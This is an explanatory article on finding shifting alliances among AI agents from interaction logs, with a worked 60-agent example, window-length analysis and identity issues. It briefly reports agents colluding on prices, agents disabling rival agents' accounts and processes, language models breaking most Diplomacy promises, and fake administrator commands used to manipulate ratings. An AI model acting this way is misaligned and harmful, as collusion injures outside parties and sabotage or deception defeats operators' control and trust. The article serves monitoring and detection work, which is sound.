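# Detecting shifting alliances in temporal interaction networks of artificial agents

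## Agents, interactions and alliances

Detecting shifting alliances among artificial agents is a branch of network analysis. Analysts begin with a record of which AI agents dealt with which others, and when. They then try to find groups of agents that start or stop favouring one another, and to date the change. Researchers developed the methods before these agents existed, for use on phone calls, e-mail, scientific co-authorship and industrial quality control.

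An agent here is an AI system that acts over many steps and can exchange messages or share resources with others. Some deployments run many such agents together for weeks or months. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) cite customer-service fleets, research assistants, agents that manage infrastructure, and systems that mix agents from several vendors. They count "emergent coalitions" among the properties that tests lasting minutes or hours cannot reveal. Their platform, a simulated town that ran for 15 days, stored every action, line of dialogue, vote and tool call. An interaction log is a timestamped record of this kind, showing which agent did what to, with or beside which other agent. An operator can easily keep such a log but can hardly read all of it, and Akkil and colleagues point out that constant human oversight would limit the whole system to human speed.

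Operators have particular reason to watch which agents group together. Agents may cooperate in ways nobody planned. In one experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report by the AI developer Anthropic on its own models, competing sellers with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents may also act against each other. When Anthropic gave three agents incompatible instructions for the same software, they disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts to kill one another's processes. A fault in one agent may also pass to those it works with, a risk that Akkil and colleagues call "cross-agent contamination". An operator who knows the current groups knows which agents to check next. Some shared failures have other causes. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of code the same name, most likely because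 they ran on the same model and faced the same situation.

### A running example

In an invented deployment, 60 agents work in three teams of 20, called A, B and C, for 90 days. A tie is a link between two agents whose logged interactions meet a stated rule, here at least one message in a day. Each day, two agents have a tie with probability 0.30 if they are on the same team and 0.05 if they are not, independently of all other pairs and days.

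A team of 20 contains 190 pairs. The three teams therefore contain 570 pairs, and the other 1,200 of the 1,770 possible pairs run across teams. The expected number of ties in a day is

570 × 0.30 + 1,200 × 0.05 = 171 + 60 = 231.

The variance is 570 × 0.30 × 0.70 + 1,200 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 177, so the standard deviation is about 13.

On day 61, four agents of team A and four of team B form an alliance. The daily probability of a tie rises from 0.05 to 0.30 for each of the 16 pairs that join an allied A member to an allied B member, and nothing else changes. This adds 4 ties a day on average.

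| Expected ties per day | Days 1–60 | Days 61–90 | Standard deviation before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 agents | 231 | 235 | 13.3 |
| One allied agent, with anyone | 7.7 | 8.7 | 2.4 |
| Among the eight allied agents | 4.4 | 8.4 | 1.8 |
| On the 16 cross-team pairs | 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.9 |

The total number of ties is nearly useless as a signal, since about two in five ordinary days have 235 ties or more. The count for a single allied agent is little better. The rise across the 16 pairs is more than four standard deviations, so an operator who knew which pairs to watch would notice it almost at once. Most of the difficulty is in finding those pairs, because there are about 70 million ways to pick four agents from each of two teams.

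The example is simpler than any real log. Its agents are all equally active, its days are independent, and its alliance forms at full strength from one day to the next.

### Networks that carry times

A temporal network is a set of agents and the ties between them, with a record of when each tie exists. In their survey *Community Discovery in Dynamic Networks*, Rossetti and Cazabet (2017) represent each tie as (*u*, *v*, *t*ₛ, *t*ₑ), where *u* and *v* are nodes and *t*ₛ and *t*ₑ are the start and end times. For a lasting relation, such as membership of the same project, this is enough to reconstruct the network at any moment. But messages take almost no time, so a network of messages is nearly empty at any given second, and an analyst has to group them over some period to study them.

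A snapshot is the network of all ties within one interval, which is a day in the running example. A window is the recent period over which an analyst pools ties before computing anything, for instance the last seven snapshots.

A network can change in its activity or in its structure. Activity is how many agents take part, which ones, and how many ties there are. Structure is who is tied to whom, given that level of activity. Ali (2026), in *A Two-Count Baseline for Change Detection on Dynamic Networks*, illustrates the difference with a record of contacts among students in a dormitory. Over Christmas 2008 the number of active students fell from 34–43 a day to 3–8. An alarm at Christmas would correctly indicate a change, but it would not be evidence that the students had rearranged their friendships, because most of them had left. If two students instead swapped all their contacts, every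 count would stay the same and only the structure would change. The alliance in the running example is close to this second case, with a large change on 16 pairs and hardly any change in the volume of traffic.

### Contact, community, alliance and collusion

Inferring an alliance between agents from an exchange of messages takes several steps. These steps are easy to skip, but each needs its own evidence.

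A contact is a single log entry in which two agents interact or act side by side. It may mean only that a scheduler assigned both to the same file.

A community is a set of agents with more ties among themselves than a stated null model predicts. The null model describes how the network would look if nothing of interest were going on. Fortunato and Newman (2022) concede in *20 years of network community detection* that the problem of finding communities is "not very well posed". Most researchers want groups with more ties inside than between them, but many definitions fit that description, and the null model determines how many ties count as "more". Fortunato's earlier review, *Community detection in graphs* (2009), explains the most popular null model, in which the analyst rewires the network at random while holding each node's expected number of ties at its observed value. All agents in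 the running example are equally busy, so this gives every pair the same chance of a tie, about 0.13. Each team would then have about 25 internal ties a day, but it actually has 57, so each team is a community.

That finding is correct but of no use to an operator who set up the teams. A null model that already includes the teams is better for this purpose. A block model is a random network model in which the chance of a tie depends only on the groups of the two agents. The first 60 days of the example follow one exactly, with three groups and two probabilities. The teams no longer stand out against this model, since it predicts 57 ties. The eight allied agents do stand out from day 61, with 8.4 ties a day among themselves where the model predicts 4.4.

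Methods that place every agent in exactly one community have a further difficulty here, because the eight agents keep dealing with their own teams. Putting the eight in a separate group would cut about 38 ties a day between them and their teammates, while keeping together fewer than 5 ties a day across the teams. The best division of the network into separate groups is therefore still A, B and C, and an analyst who relied on it alone would see no change on day 61.

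An alliance is a set of agents that favour one another over outsiders for a time. The term describes how agents behave, so a community in the interaction network is evidence of an alliance but doesn't prove one, because the ties could look exactly the same if the operator had given the same eight agents a joint task on day 61. Agents can also have an understanding without exchanging messages. Anthropic removed every direct channel between its competing sellers, and they still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. A message log would have contained no ties between them. Some platforms also store agents' notes on one another, as in the work of Akkil and colleagues, where the notes include labels for alliance, conflict and trust. These labels record what an agent declared, which may not match how it then behaves.

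Collusion is narrower again. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, set two conditions for a group of two or more agents:

- Communication: the members have exchanged information. They may have done so through intermediaries, or merely by observing one another's past actions.
- Harm: every member takes an action that leaves someone outside the group worse off.

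Matching prices on a public board can therefore qualify, even if the sellers never write to each other. Rose and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether language models have coherent preferences by which to measure gain and loss, so the operator or some other outside party decides what counts as harm. The injured party can also be something other than an agent, such as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that was broken into in 2026.

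A stricter form of the definition adds a causal condition, that an agent would not have taken the harmful action without a given communication. Rose and colleagues drop this condition in practice because testing it means rerunning the episode without the message, which is often impossible. They require only that the communication and the harmful actions occur together. Coordination, as they define it, requires neither communication nor harm to others.

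An analysis of ties can test only part of the definition. Ties provide evidence about the communication condition but none about harm, which can be established only by examining what the agents did and who was hurt by it. For example, eight agents that pass each other useful test results and eight that cover up each other's mistakes could produce identical networks.

### What changes, and how analysts look for it

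Palla, Barabási and Vicsek (2007), in *Quantifying social group evolution*, followed groups of co-authors and of mobile-phone users over time and listed six things that can happen to a group. With the eight allied agents as the case, they are:

- Birth: the group forms, as on day 61.
- Growth: a ninth agent, say from team C, begins to deal with the eight as freely as they deal with each other.
- Contraction: the group loses a member.
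- Merger: the eight and some other alliance become one group.
- Split: the eight part into two groups that no longer favour each other.
- Death: the group dissolves, and the 16 pairs fall back to 0.05.

Later authors added two more, which Rossetti and Cazabet include in their survey: a group may continue unchanged, or vanish for a while and return. Applying the list requires judgment. If an alliance replaces its members one at a time until none of the original eight is left, somebody has to decide whether it is still the same alliance. Rossetti and Cazabet compare this to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about a ship whose planks are all replaced, and hold that any answer is to some degree arbitrary.

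A change point is a time at which the process that generates the ties changes. Peel and Clauset (2014), in *Detecting change points in the large-scale structure of evolving networks*, distinguish it from an anomaly, which is a snapshot that departs from an unchanged norm. In the running example, a day with 260 ties would be an anomaly, and none of the events above, if the probabilities were the same the next day as before. Day 61 is a change point, although it may look ordinary, because the probabilities are different from then on.

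Methods for finding such changes fall into three families. Window methods pool recent ties, compute a quantity from them, and repeat this as the window moves forward. Community-tracking methods find the groups at each moment and link them through time. Change-point methods test whether one model of how ties form fits a whole stretch of the record, or whether the periods before and after some date need different models. Analysts often combine these methods. Peel and Clauset, for example, fit a model of nested communities inside a sliding window and test for a change point within that window.

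Detection may be retrospective, using a completed record, or live, while the agents are still running. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the theory of live detection, which aims to raise an alarm as soon as possible after a change. A false alarm is one raised when no change has taken place, such as an alarm on day 40 of the running example. The average run length is the expected number of snapshots before the first false alarm when nothing changes, so a longer one is better. The detection delay is the time from a change to the alarm it causes, which is seven days if the alarm for the new alliance comes on day 68. Lowering the alarm threshold usually shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

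## Turning agent logs into a network

All of these methods take a network as input, which an analyst has to build from the log. The same 90 days of records can yield three clear teams, no teams, or ties between nearly everyone, depending on which entries the analyst counts as ties and which entries they attribute to the same agent.

### Which events make a tie

Direct messages are the simplest case, because each log entry names a sender and a recipient. Transfers of money, credits or computing time also name both parties. They are stronger evidence than messages that one agent favours another, because the giver gives up a resource.

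A reply also names two agents, but the platform may have brought them together. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is an extreme case. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, drew a tie from one agent to another whenever the first commented on the second's post, which gave 68,207 ties among 22,620 agents. In 85.9 per cent of first contacts, the commenter was responding to a new post with fewer than ten upvotes, which Li attributes to the feed. Only 0.8 per cent came from mentions. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, followed the site for 40 days. When a post drew comments, the first arrived after a median of 55 seconds, and their classifier found no argumentative connection to the post in 64.6 per cent of comments. A cluster of such ties may show only which agents were active when a post went up.

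The rule also needs a threshold. In the running example, one message in a day makes a tie. If messages within each pair arrive at random at a constant rate, a pair with a 0.30 chance of at least one message in a day has a 0.05 chance of two or more, and a pair with a 0.05 chance of at least one has about a 0.001 chance of two or more. Requiring two messages would therefore cut the network from 231 ties a day to about 30. The expected number of ties among the new alliance's 16 cross-team pairs would rise from 0.02 to 0.8 a day after the change, compared with a rise from 0.8 to 4.8 under the one-message rule. The rise is proportionally larger with the two-message rule, but none of the 16 pairs would have a tie on 44 per cent of days after the change.

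### Shared files and tools

Agents can work together without addressing each other, by editing the same file or calling the same tool. The log then links agents to files or tools, and an analyst has to convert these links into links between agents. This is usually done by projection, which links any two agents that used the same file or tool.

A file with *m* users produces one tie for every pair of them, or *m*(*m* − 1)/2 ties, so 5 users produce 10 ties and 20 users produce 190. If all 60 agents in the running example open one instruction file on the same day, projection produces 1,770 ties, connecting every possible pair, and the network no longer shows the teams. This can happen in real deployments, such as one where nearly every agent edited the same wiki pages.

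Smaller files can instead make agents look allied when they are not. If the eight future allies all open one configuration file on day 30, projection gives 28 ties among them, more than three times the 8.4 a day that their alliance produces a month later. Projection ties together all the agents that open the same file, so a method that looks for dense groups will tend to find agents that shared a file, whether or not they are allied.

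Analysts can drop files with more than a set number of users, though any cut-off is arbitrary. A less drastic correction gives each tie a weight of 1/(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of agents that used the file, so that each user gets a total weight of 1 from it. The instruction file would then add only 1/59 to each pair. Analysts can also compare the overlap with chance. If one agent edits 10 of 100 files and another edits 20, and both choose at random, they will share 10 × 20 / 100 = 2 files on average, so sharing eight would be evidence of cooperation but sharing two would not. Real agents don't choose files at random, so a better null model fixes each file's number of users as well as each agent's number of files.

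Projection also needs a time limit, since two agents that edited the same file three weeks apart may have been working independently.

### Direction, weight and sign

A tie can have a direction, from sender to recipient. If the network omits direction, one-way messages look the same as exchanges. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1,151,825 directed ties on Moltbook, of which only 3.3 per cent were returned (18,855 pairs had ties both ways). They cite figures of 22 to 60 per cent for human platforms. Li found that 1.09 per cent were returned in a smaller sample. Mutual favour is part of what makes an alliance, and nearly all the ties in an undirected Moltbook network would lack it.

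A tie can also have a weight, such as the number of messages. Raw counts give a few busy agents great influence over the result. Four Moltbook accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4 per cent of those Li collected by 5 February, almost all of them in one day. Capping the counts or taking logarithms reduces this influence but also hides some real differences in intensity.

A tie is positive if the interaction helps the other agent and negative if it harms it. Without signs, an analyst may mistake conflict for closeness. For example, when Anthropic's three agents with incompatible instructions disabled one another's accounts, each action linked two of them, so an unsigned network would place the adversaries in one community. If the network included only positive ties, two groups that sabotage each other would look the same as two groups that ignore each other.

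Structural balance theory, from social psychology, uses both positive and negative ties. A triangle of agents is balanced if it has no negative ties or exactly two, as when two friends share an enemy. If every pair has a tie and every triangle is balanced, the agents form either a single friendly group or two camps that are friendly inside and hostile to each other. Negative ties can therefore help locate the border between alliances.

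Negative ties can come from downvotes, reverted edits, refused requests and withdrawn permissions, but many logs contain few of these. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 3,156,630 upvotes and 19,340 downvotes on Moltbook posts, and 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. However, 97.3 per cent of comments had no upvotes either, so the scarcity of downvotes does not mean that the agents got on well.

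### Ties from talk and ties from deeds

Agents' words and actions can give different signs for the same tie. Researchers can compare the two directly in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and then submit their moves at the same time. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets ordinary language models play the game. After each negotiation round, every player rates every other from −2 (enemy) to +2 (ally). These ratings form a directed, weighted, signed network.

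To compare promises with moves, the researchers tracked one model at a time, always playing France, over eight games per model. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises and sorted them into four types. Where a message held several, it kept the one it was most confident about. A second copy checked the promise against France's next set of orders, and counted failures to act as well as direct violations. The percentages of promises broken were:

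| Promise | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support another player's units | 74.4 | 65.8 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Join an attack | 62.3 | 59.8 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Not attack (defence) | 34.1 | 18.9 | 49.3 | 28.7 |
| Not interfere (neutrality) | 25.3 | 10.4 | 29.9 | 23.2 |

All four models broke 60 to 78 per cent of their promises of support and joint attack. If an analyst drew a positive tie for each promise of support by Kimi K2, about 72 per cent of those ties would have no matching action. The models kept promises of neutrality much more often, perhaps because a player can keep them by doing nothing.

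The figures probably overstate betrayal. The game engine rejected 6 to 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid, and support orders were especially error-prone, so some broken promises may have been mistakes. The judging was also imperfect. In a check on 50 messages, GPT-4o judges at three randomness settings agreed 84 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.5 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Since all the judges were the same model, they may have made the same mistakes.

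Duffy and colleagues found that players usually rated a rival lower as its army grew, so a fall in ratings can reflect the size of the rival's army rather than a new alliance against it. Talk alone could also change ratings. In a separate experiment, every other player began as Turkey's enemy, and Turkey had one negotiation phase to win them over. Lies improved a rating in 11 per cent of attempts, and fake administrator commands did so in 31 per cent.

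It is safer for an operator to build one network from messages and a separate one from actions. If two agents exchange warm messages but act with hostility, their tie will be positive in the first network and negative in the second. Adding the networks together could cancel out the two signs.

### The same agent at two times

To compare two snapshots, an analyst must match the agents in one to the agents in the other. This is usually easy with human employees, but AI agents restart, move between machines, change names and run as several copies. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define a persistent agent by its identity record, its memory and its own software. They treat the language model and the machine as replaceable, so an agent survives a restart or a change of model. If an operator runs two copies of the same saved state at once, they share a history,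 and a fork begins a new agent with its own identity and private memory.

Each of these events can produce a false change in the network:

- New name: the old agent seems to leave and a stranger seems to take over its ties.
- Copying: if both copies keep the same identifier, the analyst merges two agents into one. Suppose that a member of team A is copied in the running example and the copy joins team B. The merged agent would have about 15 ties a day instead of 7.7, split almost evenly between the two teams, and would look like a go-between.
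- New model: the identifier stays correct, but the agent may start to behave differently. Zhao and Zhao kept one agent's identity and memory intact while they replaced OpenAI's Codex with Anthropic's Claude, and they do not claim that it behaved the same afterwards. A change point on the day of such a swap could be real without any new alliance.

Swapped labels are particularly damaging. If the log swaps the identifiers of one agent in team A and one in team B, each appears to interact less with 19 teammates and more with 19 outsiders. The expected probability of a tie therefore appears to change by 0.25 on 76 pairs. The real alliance that the operator wants to find changes only 16 pairs by the same amount, so a single swap produces a difference almost five times as large.

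In *Lost in the Shuffle*, Saxena and Lyzinski (2022) studied how wrong node labels affect tests of whether two networks come from the same source. Their main test estimates the probability of each tie in both networks and sums the squared differences. If up to *k* labels may be wrong, a cautious analyst has to set the threshold high enough for the worst possible shuffle of them, which makes real changes harder to detect. In brain scans with 1,085 regions, the test could no longer tell two people apart when the threshold allowed for many more wrong labels than there were. Graph matching can partly repair the labels by searching for the relabelling that makes the two networks most alike, but this may also remove some of a real change.

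High turnover makes it harder to turn agent logs into a network. Of the Moltbook agents with at least five actions, 92.7 per cent had gone silent at least two days before Zerhoudi and colleagues stopped collecting data, and it is hard to tell from a public record which agents stopped and which returned under another name.

An operator can avoid most of these errors by logging the right identifiers from the start. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an agent's actions to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which separates one agent from another. A network analyst needs both. A sufficient log entry would contain:

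- a permanent agent identifier that the operator never reuses
- a separate identifier for each running copy, with the identifier of its parent and the time of copying
- the versions of the model, the agent's software and its memory
- the person or organisation that runs the agent
- the trigger for the action, such as a schedule, another agent or a human prompt

The display name can go in the log too, but only as a label.

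Standards for identifying agents in logs were still incomplete in 2026. In February, the US standards institute NIST (2026) was asking for comments on how to identify and audit agents. NIST also holds that each agent needs its own identifier, bound to the user or system that operates it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a common format for agent logs, has the status "Development". TinyFish, in *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, notes that the format has fields for an agent's identifier, name and version but none for who authorised it to act.

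### Who is acting

An agent may not have chosen an action even when the log identifies the agent correctly. On Moltbook, people could post through any agent whose access key they held, and about 17,000 human accounts controlled some 1.5 million registered agents. Li used the timing of posts to try to separate those the agents made on their own from those people had prompted. The agents' software activates them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, and human prompting should make the intervals less regular.

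Li measured how regularly each agent posted using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean. Intervals of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give 0.16, while intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 12, 1 and 6 hours, which have the same mean, give 1.13. The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over 14 days, and 9,838 agents had the five posts needed for a score. Li classed the 15.3 per cent below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent above 1.0 as human-influenced, and left the rest undecided.

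These percentages depend heavily on the procedure. Li's earlier version, from five days before, put them at 26.5 and 36.8 percent. The revision left out comments, required more posts per agent and covered a longer period.

Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on. The scores had no significant association with promotional language or with the type of account that owned the agent. The main support for the method comes from a security breach that took Moltbook offline and reset every agent's access, so that owners had to reconnect them by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted had irregular timing, which Li takes as evidence that people brought them back. But the paper also reports a jump in the autonomous share over the days after the restart and attributes it to scheduled agents returning before their human operators, which contradicts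 the first explanation.

Irregular timing is also weak evidence of a human, because automated agents can produce it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents still present at the end of their study, yet these agents were plainly automated. One had performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds. The result does not carry over exactly to Li's method because they counted comments as well as posts, but the same problem can arise with posts alone. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes and posts five times, one second apart, has a coefficient of variation of 2.0, so Li's method would class it as strongly human-influenced even though it follows a perfect schedule. A low coefficient is still reasonable evidence of a schedule.

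The four accounts that wrote a third of the comments appeared together on 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. A projection of shared posts would show them as a close alliance, but Li concludes that one operator probably ran all four from a script. The earlier version also found 6,823 agents, 31 per cent of the total, in batches with nearly identical names. In the revised data, 39 per cent of comments had a blank author field and cannot be assigned to anyone.

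### Keeping the content of messages

A network that records only ties between agents discards what they wrote. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) keeps this content by giving each agent a new node at every time step, which stores the agent's reply as a list of numbers produced by the language model BERT. A directed edge runs from one agent's node to another's at the next step if the second agent read the first one's reply. With one step per day, 60 agents over 90 days would need 5,400 nodes. This layout can represent the copying of an agent directly, since one node can have two successors.

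GUARDIAN looks for false or malicious replies in group discussions. A neural network learns to reconstruct both the content and the edges, and the system removes the agent whose node the neural network reconstructs worst. The researchers tested it on discussions among three to seven agents, not on alliances. On a set of mathematics problems, the accuracy of the version that used earlier steps fell from 55.1 per cent with three agents to 45.5 per cent with seven, while that of a version that used only the current step rose from 50.2 to 53.2 per cent. More history did not help the larger groups, and it is unclear how the method would perform with 60 agents.

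### Choices and the errors they invite

| Choice | Error it invites |
|---|---|
| Replies as ties | Mistaking the feed's selection for the agents' preferences |
| A high threshold | Missing alliances that exchange few messages |
| Shared files as ties | Finding a group wherever many agents used one file |
| No direction | Counting broadcasts as exchanges |
| Raw counts as weights | Letting a few busy accounts determine the groups |
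| No sign | Placing adversaries in the same community |
| Promises as ties | Counting cooperation that never took place |
| Names as identifiers | Treating a renamed agent as a newcomer, or two copies as one agent |
| Timing as a sign of human control | Classing automated bursts as human prompting |
| Message content in the nodes | Grouping agents by subject when they have no other connection |

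## Choosing the time window

A single day of ties gives little information about any one pair of agents. In the running example, an ordinary pair from different teams has a tie on one day in twenty, and an allied pair has one on only three days in ten. Analysts therefore pool several days, and the number they pool can determine whether an alliance appears in the results.

### Sliding-window estimation

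The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the last *w* snapshots.
2. Compute a quantity from them, such as the share of days on which a pair had a tie.
3. Move the window forward, usually by one day, so that the newest snapshot enters and the oldest drops out.
4. Repeat until the record ends.

The result is a series of estimates, one for each position of the window.

Pooling interaction counts over the window is better than drawing a tie between any two agents that interacted at least once. In the running example, the simpler at-least-once rule would link 92 per cent of teammate pairs and 30 per cent of cross-team pairs with a seven-day window. With a 30-day window, it would link nearly all teammate pairs and 79 per cent of cross-team pairs, making the teams very hard to tell apart.

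### Noise and lag

Suppose a pair has a tie each day with probability *q*, independently of other days. One day's result has variance *q*(1 − *q*). The sum over *w* days has variance *wq*(1 − *q*), and dividing the sum by *w* to get a rate divides the variance by *w*². The estimated rate therefore has variance *q*(1 − *q*)/*w*. The mean rate across *n* independent pairs has variance *q*(1 − *q*)/(*nw*).

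A longer window reduces this noise but reacts more slowly. On the *d*-th day of a new rate, the window holds *d* new snapshots and *w* − *d* old ones, so the estimate has on average moved only *d*/*w* of the way. The new rate shows in full after *w* snapshots. For the alliance that forms on day 61, when the rate rises from 0.05 to 0.30, the figures are:

| Window | Standard deviation before the change, one pair | Standard deviation before the change, mean of 16 pairs | Expected estimate on day 67 | New rate shows in full |
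|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.218 | 0.054 | 0.30 | Day 61 |
| 7 days | 0.082 | 0.021 | 0.30 | Day 67 |
| 30 days | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.11 | Day 90 |

For one pair, the rise of 0.25 is about one standard deviation with a one-day window, three with a seven-day window and six with a 30-day window. But the 30-day window reaches six only when it covers the alliance's entire recorded life. A change that is *d* days old is largest, in standard deviations, in a window of exactly *d* days, so no single length is best for both new and old alliances. A shorter window discards useful days, and a longer one dilutes them with earlier ones.

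The operator also has to find the 16 allied pairs among the 1,200 pairs that cross team lines. With a seven-day window, a threshold of three or more ties flags about six of the allied pairs, along with about four ordinary pairs that reach it by chance. With a 30-day window, a threshold of six or more ties also flags about four ordinary pairs, but it flags about 15 of the allied pairs by day 90.

These figures are for independent days. If agents work in bursts, a tie today makes one tomorrow more likely, so each extra day adds less information. If the correlation between successive days were 0.5 and halved with each further day of separation, the variance of a 30-day estimate would nearly triple.

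### Alliances that come and go

Some alliances may form and dissolve repeatedly, so a window often contains a switch. Pambukyan and Nersisyan (2026), in *Sliding-Window Detection of Hidden Regimes under Stochastic Switching*, calculated how much such a switch impairs detection. Their estimator is given the average level of each of two states and assigns the window to the state whose level is nearer the window's average. In the running example, the levels would be 0.05 and 0.30, with the dividing line at 0.175.

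They proved that a switch inside the window leads to a wrong answer exactly half the time, averaged over its possible positions and both directions. The proof pairs each window with its mirror image. A window with three allied days followed by four ordinary ones has the same mix of data as one with four ordinary days followed by three allied ones. The estimator gives the same answer for both, and since the current state differs, it is right in one case and wrong in the other. The total error is therefore at most

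*P*(*w*) + *s*(*w* − 1)/2,

where *P*(*w*) is the error from noise alone and *s* is the probability of a switch on a given day.

If a pair spends half its time in each state and switches once every 100 days on average, this bound is lowest, at 14 per cent, with a 17-day window. For the 16 pairs pooled, it is lowest, at 2 per cent, with a four-day window. Pooling therefore allows a much shorter window, but an operator has to know which pairs belong together.

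An operator will rarely know the switch rate well, but misjudging it by a factor of two has a limited effect when switches are rare. In that case, Pambukyan and Nersisyan found that assuming half the true rate raised the error by at most 10 per cent, and assuming double raised it by at most 24 per cent. It is therefore safer to underestimate the rate, which gives a longer window.

If there are more than two possible states, averaging over a window can also suggest a state that never occurred. When a pair of agents jumps from almost no contact to very frequent contact, the average passes through intermediate values, so the pair temporarily looks like moderate collaborators.

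For a completed record, an analyst can centre the window on the day in question. A switch then causes errors only if it falls near the centre, and the resulting error grows with the square root of the window's length instead of the length itself. A live monitor can't centre the window without waiting for later days.

### Flat windows and fading weights

A flat window gives every day in it equal weight. The main alternative is an exponential average, which multiplies the previous estimate by a factor *γ* and adds 1 − *γ* times today's value, so older days count for less. With this average, an operator needs to store only one number per pair of agents.

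The two are comparable when their noise is equal. According to *Anytime Tail Averaging* (2019), an exponential average has the variance of a flat window of (1 + *γ*)/(1 − *γ*) items, so *γ* = 0.75 matches seven days. The shares of a sudden change that each shows are:

| Days of the new rate | Flat, 7 days | Fading, *γ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 25% |
| 3 | 43% | 58% |
| 7 | 100% | 87% |
| 14 | 100% | 98% |

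An exponential average reacts faster than a flat window at first but takes longer to adjust fully. Pambukyan and Nersisyan compared both with the best possible estimator, which uses the full probabilities of ties and switches. As switches become very rare, the best flat window makes twice as many errors as that estimator, and the best exponential average makes at most 1.39 times as many. The differences are smaller at realistic switch rates. *Anytime Tail Averaging*, a paper on averaging in optimisation, favours a sliding window when values change quickly and then settle, because an exponential average never drops the early values completely.

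A flat window also produces a second, false break when an unusual day leaves it. When projection turns the shared configuration file of day 30 into 28 ties, a seven-day average of ties among the eight future allies jumps from 4.4 to 7.8 a day, close to the 8.4 of the real alliance, and stays there until day 36. On day 37 it falls back, as if an alliance had ended, but only because day 30 has left the window. An exponential average jumps higher, to 10.3, but then declines gradually without a second break.

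### Drifts made of noise

Successive windows share most of their data. With daily steps, two neighbouring seven-day windows have six days in common, so their estimates have a correlation of 6/7, or 0.86, even if the days are independent. For 30-day windows the correlation is 0.97. The estimates therefore rise and fall smoothly, in ways that look like trends.

Slutzky (1937), in *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*, demonstrated this with the last digits of numbers drawn in a government lottery. He added the digits ten at a time, moving one place at each step, and plotted a stretch of the sums beside an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877. The two curves looked alike, although the digits were random.

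In a quiet period, an above-average seven-day estimate has about an 83 per cent chance of being followed by another the next day, compared with 50 per cent for independent estimates. Ten high estimates in a row are therefore much weaker evidence than they appear. The 90-day record contains 61 different 30-day windows, but at most three can be chosen without overlap.

### False cycles from the working rhythm

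Agents' activity often follows a timetable. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, found that 54.8 per cent of Moltbook posts over 12 days fell in the same six hours of the day. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment on the same site in which a scheduler woke each agent every 20 minutes for a week. The researchers restarted failed sessions by hand, sometimes at a different frequency, so a change in an agent's rhythm can also come from its operator.

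A window that doesn't hold a whole number of cycles turns a steady rhythm into an apparent change. Suppose that teammates in the running example have a tie with probability 0.36 on weekdays and 0.15 at weekends, which still averages 0.30. The expected estimates are:

| Window | Lowest estimate in the week | Highest estimate in the week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.276 | 0.360 |
| 7 days | 0.300 | 0.300 |
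| 10 days | 0.276 | 0.318 |
| 28 days | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 30 days | 0.290 | 0.304 |

With the five-day window, the teams would seem to loosen and tighten every week. The swing is small with the 30-day window, but it still amounts to 8 ties a day across all teammates, about four times the noise in that average. A 28-day window is a better choice because it covers exactly four weeks.

The length of a snapshot can cause the same problem. If an analyst cuts a log with a daily rhythm into 20-hour snapshots, each snapshot starts four hours earlier in the day than the last, and the series repeats every five days even though no agent has a five-day cycle.

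Similar effects appear in people's mobile-phone networks, where *Effects of time window size and placement* (2012) found that weekends differed from weekdays in short windows and that holidays produced anomalies in longer ones. Brain researchers have a rule that a window should last at least one full cycle of the slowest rhythm in the signal. *Schizophrenia Shows Disrupted Links between Brain Volume and Dynamic Functional Connectivity* cites later work that found this rule too cautious when noise is moderate. But in simulations where the true state was known, *How Sensitive Are Conventional MEG Functional Connectivity Metrics With Sliding Windows* reports poor results for very short states, and a stronger signal helped only moderately.

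### Letting the record choose

Some researchers choose the window from the data. *Evolving nature of human contact networks with its impact on epidemic processes* (2019) uses the length at which neighbouring snapshots are most alike, which was about 30 days in the phone networks it studied. *Quantitative Evaluation of Snapshot Graphs for the Analysis of Temporal Networks* (2021) found that widening the window can make successive networks less stable.

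de Meijere, Karsai and Iñiguez (2026), in *Universal time scales linking structure and dynamics in temporal networks*, look instead for the length at which ties change most. They drew a tie if a pair interacted at least once in a window, and measured how often a missing tie appeared in the next one. In all 39 records they studied, this was most frequent at some intermediate length. Very short windows leave most ties missing in both, and very long ones make them permanent. Records with burstier interactions needed longer windows.

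The window length at which turnover peaks depends on how often pairs ordinarily interact, so it is a poor guide to alliances. If days are independent, the peak comes at the length that gives a pair an even chance of at least one tie. In the running example, that is about two days for teammates and 13 or 14 for cross-team pairs, calculated from only the first 60 days, when nothing changes. If an operator chose the window with the most turnover, chance would create and remove more ties than at any other length.

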